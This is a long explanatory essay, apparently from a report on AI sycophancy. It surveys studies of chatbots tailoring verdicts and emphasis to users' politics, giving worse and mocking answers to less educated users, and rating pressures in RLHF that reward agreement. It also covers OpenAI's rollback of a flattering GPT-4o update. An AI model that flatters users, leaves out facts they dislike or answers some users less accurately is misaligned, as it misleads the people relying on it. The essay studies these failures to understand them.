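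The replies also give readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest only asserted a verdict. X has begun limiting replies to paying subscribers at busy times, although anyone can read an answer once it is posted.

X already had something closer to a common reference in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. A successful note appears directly under the post, so people who see the post also see the note, whatever their politics. But the system is slow and covers few posts. Of the 29,294 queried posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 3.3 per cent carried a displayed note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note.

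The rules of Community Notes also prevent a note from appearing if it says that a post is accurate. That gap matters because people who disagree need a reference that can confirm a claim as well as refute one. Grok can confirm claims, and when it gave a definite verdict on a post that someone had questioned, the verdict was "true" 51.4 per cent of the time.

Grok's use as a reference may be coming at the expense of Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected the trend in Community Notes from the three months before Grok arrived. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. That doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall. If it did, X's users have partly replaced a slow reference that required agreement among volunteers with a fast one that doesn't.

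X is unusual. Bobek and colleagues point out that most of the assistants social media companies have added to their products talk to each user in private. Vox describes an advantage of this privacy. Admitting a mistake in front of other people can feel like a loss of status, but nobody is watching when a user concedes a point to a chatbot. Ruth might change her mind about the cameras more easily alone with a model than in a thread where Tom is waiting to gloat.

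### When each side has its own model

For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, published in July 2026, He, Horne and Nevo built two partisan fact-checking bots from a single model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets and was told to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Participants saw examples of each bot's outlets, such as *The Guardian* for the left-leaning bot and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Both bots had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and, if possible, cite one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes.

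In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed four of them with each bot, and then rated them again. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and discussed all eight headlines with it. The table gives the average change in trust.

| The bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called a true headline true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
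| Correctly called a false headline false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrongly called a true headline false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Wrongly called a false headline true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bot's politics made surprisingly little difference. People lowered their trust in false headlines to a similar degree whether or not they thought the bot shared their views. The researchers found one exception. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines that were politically distant from the participant rose less when the participant also saw the bot as politically distant.

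This suggests that Ruth and Tom could get the same verdict even if they used different chatbots. But both bots labelled most headlines correctly, the left-leaning one between 88 and 91 per cent and the right-leaning one between 80 and 91 per cent, depending on the experiment and the type of headline. Even if they had never made the same mistake, both would have been right about roughly two headlines in three. They differed mainly in the sources they used and how they framed the answer, and the requirement to consult fact-checkers probably helped their verdicts agree.

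A partisan bot without that requirement might do much worse. As the table shows, wrongly calling a true headline false lowered people's trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it, so people were following the verdict even when it was wrong.

Political leaning mattered little here, which is a little puzzling because naming Grok divided people by party in Renault and colleagues' survey. This may be because participants had no prior experience with the two experimental bots, while Grok has a famous owner and several public scandals. Participants in He and colleagues' study also had to hold at least one exchange with the bot, so they had an explanation to judge as well as a label.

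When participants in the second experiment could choose a bot, 88.8 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, as did about a quarter of moderates. This political split resembles the one between Grok and Perplexity on X.

Outside the laboratory, it has so far proved hard to give rival models different values. The Argument describes an experiment by Kelsey Piper, who put the same 15 questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek and found broadly liberal values in all of them, even when she asked in other languages. When Musk's company instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it was praising Hitler within days, and the company withdrew many of the changes. One later analysis still placed Grok slightly to the left of Anthropic's Claude, although *The New York Times*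 found that it had moved to the right on government and the economy. The essay allows that a sustained effort costing a few hundred million dollars might produce a model with different values.

Suppose that Tom and Ruth use different models. Each model is right 90 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently, and both neighbours know this. The models will give the same verdict 82 per cent of the time. If Ruth and Tom find that both models answered "true", the combined evidence is 9 times 9, or 81 to 1. Ruth's probability that the cameras helped then rises from 0.20 to 0.95, compared with 0.69 from a single model, and Tom's rises to nearly 1. If the verdicts conflict, they cancel out, and both neighbours should keep their original probabilities. Two honest models are therefore a better reference than one, provided that people consult both. In practice the models share much of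 their training data and probably some of their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 81 to 1.

Conflicting verdicts become a problem if each neighbour reads only one model. Each may then hear what they already believed, as if a flatterer had answered them both. With honest models, this happens only 9 per cent of the time. In another 9 per cent of cases, each hears the opposite of what they believed and they switch sides, with Tom at 0.31 and Ruth at 0.69. If each side's model favours that side's view, more of the conflicts will confirm what each neighbour already believed.

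A model with a known slant can still be useful to both sides if it gives everyone the same slanted answer, because they can allow for the slant, as newspaper readers seem to do. Anyone who thinks Grok leans Musk's way should find its verdict on the Minneapolis video more persuasive than the same verdict from a neutral source.

Ruth can also open Tom's chatbot to see what its users are reading, much as she might buy his newspaper. But if the chatbot tailors its answers, asking it a question won't show her the answer Tom got, because her answer will be tailored to her.

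## Do models tell different users different things?

Ruth can't see the answer Tom would get, but a researcher can pose as each of them in a swapped-user test. Repeating the question more often lets the test detect smaller differences. Suppose the researcher asks 50 times as each neighbour whether the cameras made the road safer, and the model says yes to Tom 45 times and to Ruth 30 times. If the user's identity didn't affect the answer, chance would produce a gap wider than 17 percentage points only about one time in twenty, so this 30-point gap is good evidence of tailoring. With five repeats each, the gap would have to exceed 50 points to meet the same standard.

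The researcher also has to decide how the model gets information about the user. This could come from a stated opinion, a party label, a short biography or weeks of old chats, and a model may respond to one of these but ignore another. How to judge the answers depends on the question. If the evidence settles it, a model that changes its verdict depending on the user must be giving some users a wrong answer. If the question is about values, no verdict is correct, and a model that sets out both sides for everyone treats users equally.

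### Settled questions and contested ones

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, asked six models both kinds of question. In each of 7,500 conversations, a scripted user chatted about a topic for seven messages and revealed a view on it. The user then asked the test question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and user, and registered the design before collecting the data.

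GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were also among the models tested, scored the answers from 0 to 10. On climate change, 10 means agreeing with the scientific consensus that warming is serious and human-caused. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The averages below exclude refusals, which include answers that describe both sides without taking one.

| Model | Climate: strong sceptic | Climate: strong believer | Abortion: lowest and highest average for any type of user | Abortion: answers refused |
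|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 4.82 to 8.40 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 | too few answers to compare | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.09 to 8.21 | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 6.65 to 8.35 | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.47 | 10.00 | no answers | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 0.07 to 4.05 | 85% |

On climate change, four of the six models gave the strongest sceptics and the strongest believers practically the same verdict. All six condemned Nazism as firmly to a sympathizer as to a neutral user, and a further test on vaccine safety gave similar results.

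Grok was the main exception. It averaged 9.64 on climate when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, and about a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. Pressing for a direct answer moved Grok back towards the consensus by 0.85 of a point each time. Even with convinced believers it averaged only 8.35, so something in the preliminary chat besides the user's opinion must have shifted it too. Gemma rarely departed from the consensus, but it declined to take a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics, the people most likely to learn from one.

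The models differed much more on abortion. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, telling strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offering strong conservatives a compromise. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives but in only 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Some of those positions leaned liberal and some conservative, so this isn't simple flattery, but a conservative and a liberal could still reach different conclusions about whether Claude has a view. Gemma refused all 900 times, which is perfectly uniform. Refusing to answer a question of values needn't stop a model from being a common reference for the facts.

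The models that held steady on climate can tailor their answers on other topics. When Timoneda's users talked about pineapple on pizza, every model shifted its answers towards the user's taste. Claude, for example, averaged 4.5 with opponents and 8.2 with fans.

An average over all users can hide these differences. Timoneda had run the same script on Grok 3 five months earlier. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, so the two versions look alike. But with strong liberals, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 when it took a position, while Grok 4.3 averaged no higher than 4.7 at any of the three turns.

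### There may be no neutral user

Researchers often compare each user with a "neutral" one who reveals nothing about themselves. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with this comparison. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, multiple-choice survey questions, changing only an opening sentence in which the asker states their politics. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on the 500 questions that most divide the two parties.

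| How the asker introduces themselves | Answers closer to Democrats', range across six models |
|---|---|
| As a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| As a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the researchers' main measure, the models shifted eight times as far to the right for conservatives as they did to the left for progressives. This may be because the models were already tailoring their answers to users who gave no introduction. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which option such a user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the progressive and 19 per cent for the conservative. Asked to describe the user, they usually guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. The models also had less room to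 move left than right, which may help explain the difference.

Ruth and Tom can ignore this puzzle, because they only care about the distance between their two answers. For every model in the study, the progressive and the conservative got answers at least 42 percentage points apart. These were questions of opinion, though, so the gap doesn't show that the models gave them different facts. The opening sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", is also a little ambiguous, because a model might take it as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would.

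*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models and found smaller gaps. Each model received a short biography of the user, followed by questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, and GPT-6 Luna's differed by 0.68. For the open-weight models, which anyone can download, the gap ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. The user's race, gender, age and education affected the answers far less than their stated politics.

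Haiku and Luna are not their makers' strongest models, so these results don't show how much the leading models tailor their answers. Missing answers can also hide unequal treatment. The researchers left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this comparison because it gave a usable answer to only 59 per cent of the biography prompts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

People also reveal their politics through the words they choose, even with every memory feature turned off. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in such terms, for example "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model took in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs in the multiple-choice version,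 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in no more than 0.9 per cent. The researchers ran each question five times and the multiple-choice answers were mostly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain Luna's figure.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) suggests how such a small signal could change so much of an answer. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, represents partisan identity as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When the researchers pushed the activations along that direction, the model reversed its stance on political questions, changed its rhetoric and, in some cases, invented politicians and organizations to match. Larger models may work differently.

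### A label and an opinion have different effects

A user who says "I'm a conservative and I oppose this rule" gives the model both an identity and an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately across 13 models and 450 political dilemmas. Each dilemma comes with a short invented news item containing evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage. Low-paid workers' hourly earnings then rise by 20 per cent, and 12 per cent of small businesses report moving to neighbouring areas.

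The models commented on each item under four conditions. They received no information about the user, a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion with no identity attached, or both the description and the opinion. Three AI judges then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

Every model shifted towards the politics it associated with the description, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved 15.8 points on this 20-point scale between the user types that shifted it furthest left and furthest right, while Mistral Small 3.2 moved 4.0. The ranking was almost reversed when users stated their opinions. Left-wing and right-wing opinions drew answers 8.3 points apart from Mistral and 10.3 points apart from Llama 3.3 70B, which had also been among the models that shifted least in response to descriptions. Kimi moved 5.2 points in the opposite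 direction to the user's opinions, leaning left when the user leaned right.

Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two sensitivities was −0.76, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Thirteen models are too few to establish a general law, but enough to show that testing one cue can't replace testing the other. For example, Kimi would have seemed robust in a test that used only stated opinions.

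The two cues together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The average shift with both cues was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the separate shifts add up to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts, perhaps because once a model has inferred the user's politics from one cue, the other adds little information.

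When a user's political label conflicted with the opinion they expressed, models sometimes followed the label. Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right when a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion. If Tom were a conservative who liked speed cameras, a model like this might tailor its answer to what other conservatives think and give him the case against them, even though he disagrees with it.

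The prompts probably exaggerate the effect of identity. The researchers told the model it was writing an analysis for a user with a given background, which sounds like an invitation to tailor, and asked for an opinion. The descriptions also gave much more than a label. One described a group that favours restrictions on abortion and prefers military strength to diplomacy. But each test was a single exchange, and Fu and colleagues think longer conversations could produce larger shifts. The judges' scores are also rough, with a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings on 100 answers from the condition with both cues.

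### Leaving out the other side's figures

The judges in this study also flagged a comment if it left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's, or if it treated one position as the only defensible one.

| What the model knew about the user | Left out one side's facts | Treated one side as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Identity | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
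| Identity and opinion | 39% | 49% |

Fu and colleagues print one example in full. In the news item, a region tightened its air quality standards, after which investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22 per cent and manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12 per cent. The user, a religious conservative, complains about what the rules cost local firms. Llama's reply refers to the unfair burden on small businesses and families and suggests a more balanced approach, but leaves out the rise in investment. Nothing in the reply contradicts the news item, so a fact-checker would find no errors.

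### Do a hundred people get the same facts?

In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how the facts a model gives differ from user to user. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccines, tariffs and the job market. They repeated each request for 100 invented people, whose age, sex, character and occupation appeared in the prompt.

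To compare the answers, they turned each one into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents roughly what a text is about. If two answers have embeddings u and v, their cosine similarity is

u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. Each model's score is its average similarity across pairs of people. The scores ran from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.91 for Grok-3, with a mean of 0.87.

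A score of 0.87 doesn't mean that people got 87 per cent of the same facts, so these numbers are less reassuring than they sound. "Injury crashes fell by 40 per cent" and "injury crashes rose by 40 per cent" contradict each other, but their embeddings may be very close because they share a subject and nearly all their words. "The cameras cut injuries" and "fewer people got hurt once the council had installed them" agree, but may well score lower.

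The study's examples illustrate the problem. The highest score on any topic, 0.96, went to Claude 3.5 Haiku on powerful militaries, where it opened every answer with the same statement about the United States. One of the lowest, 0.67, went to Gemma 3 4B on the job market. Banyas and colleagues attribute the low score to contradictions, citing two answers about older workers' participation in the labour force. Gemma told one person that it was rising steadily and another that it had fallen sharply in the pandemic and had been recovering since, but those statements are compatible. Gemma also told someone that workers aged 55 to 64 hold the largest share of American jobs, a false claim that only a human reader caught.

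The scores also aren't corrected for random variation. The researchers left each model's randomness at its default setting and compared answers given to different people, but didn't compare these with repeated answers to the same person. Suppose a model knows ten equally good facts about the camera road and picks five at random each time. Any two answers will share 2.5 facts on average, even if both go to Ruth. The model is tailoring only if Ruth's answers and Tom's share fewer than that on average. Without this baseline, a score of 0.87 could reflect a lot of tailoring or none.

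Some of the tailoring may also be useful. All 19 models scored below their own average on questions about the job market, which the researchers attributed to the subject changing quickly. But the prompts included people's occupations, so a nurse and a welder asking about the job market could reasonably get different facts.

### What real histories change

All these tests used invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for about two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these histories to the original model and to others and looked at what changed.

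In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained a policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student saw two answers, one written with their chat history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their political views. The history made no significant difference by itself, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics from it. When a model inferred those politics very accurately, its explanations matched the student's views a quarter to half a point more closely than when it inferred nothing. The effect was modest, but the students had mostly asked about coursework and daily life, and the histories covered only two weeks, while a commercial product might store years of chats.

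The students gave the two answers different ratings in 48 per cent of pairs. Some of these differences may not be due to tailoring, because the prompt asked for one policy out of many, and two answers written without any history could easily have named different policies too. As with the embedding scores, we would need to know how often that happens.

The other task used quarrels from the same Reddit forum as Klem and Peters's study, all of which the forum had decided against the user. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not suggest that the user was at fault in any way 30 per cent of the time. Adding a memory profile, a summary of the user drawn from their chats, raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize,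 which came with the profile, mattered more than the profile's contents.

Conversations that had nothing to do with the user also made models more agreeable, raising the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini. Tailoring can't explain this increase, because the text contained no information about the user. A cleaner test would compare the answers a model gives with one user's history to those it gives with another's, rather than to those it gives in an empty chat.

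### Less accurate answers for some users

A model can also treat users unequally without flattering anyone. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions with known answers, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies gave details such as education and nationality but no opinion on the question. Claude 3 Opus showed the largest differences in the comparison below, which uses 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

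| User | Claude 3 Opus: science | Claude 3 Opus: misconceptions | GPT-4: science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 78.2% | 96.2% |
| Highly educated American | 94.1% | 76.5% | 95.4% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8% | 77.4% | 96.0% |
| Less educated American | 91.7% | 74.1% | 96.2% |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3% | 66.2% | 95.4% |

In this comparison, being Iranian made little difference to the model's score for highly educated users. Compared with its science score for highly educated Americans, its score was about four points lower for less educated Americans and 26 points lower for less educated Iranians. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison, although it did slightly worse on science for less educated users in another part of the study.

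Part of the problem was that Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users across the experiments, compared with 3.6 per cent when it was given no user biography. It sometimes told less educated users that it couldn't answer confidently given their background, but answered the same question correctly for someone else. When the researchers read the refusals, they found that 43.7 per cent of Claude's replies to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

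Evans and colleagues had worried that an AI system might lie to the people least able to notice. Claude 3 Opus gave such people worse answers to science questions, apparently without anyone intending it to. Sycophancy is a poor explanation for this, because people don't ask science questions hoping for wrong answers.

Developers have since replaced all three models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. In 2026, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that education had little effect, but they measured political stance. A model could express the same political views to everyone and still get more science questions wrong for some users.

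### Which layer varies most?

None of these studies scored verdict, emphasis and delivery on the same answers, so any ranking of how much each varies is rough. Delivery may well vary most, but these studies barely measured it. Whether verdict or emphasis varies more depends on the question. On contested political questions, the verdict often changes with the user, sometimes to the opposite side. When the evidence is as strong as it is for climate change, most current models keep the verdict nearly fixed, and emphasis probably varies more. Two climate answers that stressed quite different facts would still score 10 on Timoneda's scale. The models in Fu and colleagues' study left out one side's evidence three times as often once the user had stated an opinion. The speed camera question falls somewhere in between, because the crash figures support one verdict but leave enough doubt for a model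 to lean either way.

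## Why do models learn to agree, and why might users choose it?

Training rewards answers that people like, and people often like to hear that they are right. That can be enough to make a model agree with Ruth and Tom in turn, without any developer telling it to.

### From ratings to agreement

After a chatbot has learned to predict text, most developers train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply by how much raters would probably like it. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters favour agreement, the reward model will tend to score it highly, and the chatbot will learn to agree more often.

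In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which features of a reply predict whether human raters prefer it. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared for Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be preferred, though not always the best. Its influence was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

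For the second link, they tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison was uneven because the persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 drafts and the correction gave no details. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still beat it 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so some were probably just fooled.

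### How a small preference grows

The last link needs some mathematics, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply. A common type of reward model assumes that the probability of raters preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r is a reply's score. Suppose Ruth's message can get only two replies, one that agrees with her and one that corrects her, and raters pick the agreeing one 60 per cent of the time. The formula then puts its score ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

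Training rewards the chatbot for high scores but penalizes it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the original. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. If the chatbot agreed with Ruth 20 per cent of the time before this training, the results are as follows.

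| Strength of training (β) | Agrees with Ruth, if raters favour agreement 60–40 | Agrees with Ruth, if raters favour correction 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a chatbot that almost always agrees. The same training would nearly eliminate agreement if raters had an equally mild preference against it.

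In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction, because the result depends on the average log-odds across pairs of agreeing and correcting replies. If raters favoured agreement 55–45 in nine pairs out of ten but correction 95–5 in the tenth, correction would have the higher average score.

The result also depends on how often the chatbot agrees at the start. One that initially agreed with a false claim only once in 1,000 replies would still do so less than 1 per cent of the time at β = 5, even with the 60–40 preference for agreement. This may partly explain why most of the models in Timoneda's tests held steady on climate change but not on abortion.

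A reward model scores a reply together with the message it answers, so it can give a high score to "the cameras only raise money" when Ruth is asking and to "the cameras prevent injuries" when Tom is. Adding raters from both sides of the argument wouldn't necessarily fix this, because both groups may prefer replies that back whoever is asking.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, choosing from more replies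 made the chosen reply more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

That still leaves a majority of questions on which correction scored higher, so RLHF need not make a model more sycophantic overall. Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects. Claude 2 became more inclined during reinforcement learning to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they instead picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from a related model, the selected replies repeated such mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute.

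### Do raters really want flattery?

Some agreement deserves a good rating. If Tom says that injury crashes fell by 40 per cent, the best reply confirms it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They used an AI model to grade how far each reply in three sets of human ratings validated the user. The gaps in the last two columns show how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

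| Ratings | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

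The preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where the user is right, so raters don't seem to reward flattery in general. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn that agreement in general earns a high score, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is also large. Because that open site ranks chatbots using voters' comparisons, a developer who wants a high rank has some reason to validate people who are in the wrong.

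Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 such sets of instructions, and with 20 opposite sets that played down the same values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test replies, compared with 36.9 per cent for the others. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions.

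### More to agree with

A chatbot needs to know a user's opinions to agree with them, and stored memories contain many of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw undeserved agreement, each in the voice of a specific invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using a different person's profile made little difference, so the increase came from the match between the profile and the message rather than from the extra text.

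The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, so people who have long chats may be less affected. But a product that retrieves the relevant memory each time a user asks a question would put the profile information next to the question again, where it does the most harm.

The app around a model can affect how readily it agrees with users, even when it has no memories of them. Klem and Peters, who used paired quarrels from Reddit to show models clearing both sides, also compared consumer apps with the same models accessed through APIs, starting a fresh conversation each time. The apps were generally more inclined to validate users, soften criticism and accept the user's framing. In the most extreme case, the odds of such behaviour were 7.56 times as high in the app. DeepSeek was an exception when judging who was in the wrong, with its app less inclined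 to side with the user. Klem and Peters suggest that companies' hidden instructions to be warm and supportive may contribute to the general pattern.

Selectable personalities let users ask for that warmth themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Ruth's choice of a warmer style should, in principle, affect only the delivery, and a menu setting may have a weaker effect than training. But it still gives the model another clue about what she would like to hear.

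### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Several of these pressures affected ChatGPT in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the app's default model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon found the updated model offering uncritical praise for virtually any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

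OpenAI described its mistakes in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

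With the thumbs-up button, unlike in most paid rating work, the person who asked the question also rates the reply, so Ruth would be judging replies about her own opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent raters do, because people favour replies that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested the idea, but the GPT-4o episode fits it.

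Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, also seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results were good.

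People evidently liked the model in a short trial, then complained about it within days. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Complaints spread quickly partly because the update reached everyone at once and the flattery was blatant. A model that only left out the facts Ruth disliked would be much harder to catch, because she would have to see Tom's answer to notice.

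OpenAI responded by planning to train models away from sycophancy, but it also argued that a single default could not suit 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company was looking for new ways to personalize its systems. Personalization is compatible with uniform truthfulness only if it is limited to how answers are delivered.

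### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest evidence on users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do.

| What users described | People affirmed it | Models affirmed it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests for personal advice (3,027) | 39% | 87% |
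| Quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong (2,000) | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Actions that could harm the user or others (6,560) | no comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did, but that figure is a gap in percentage points, which the paper elsewhere gives as 48. The models affirmed users about 2.2 times as often as people did.

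These rates leave out most of the replies, which neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025 under the same title, gives the full counts for the advice questions. Models clearly affirmed the user in about 25 per cent of all their replies, and people did so in about 12 per cent of theirs. Models still affirmed users about twice as often, but the gap is 13 points rather than 48, which is much less alarming.

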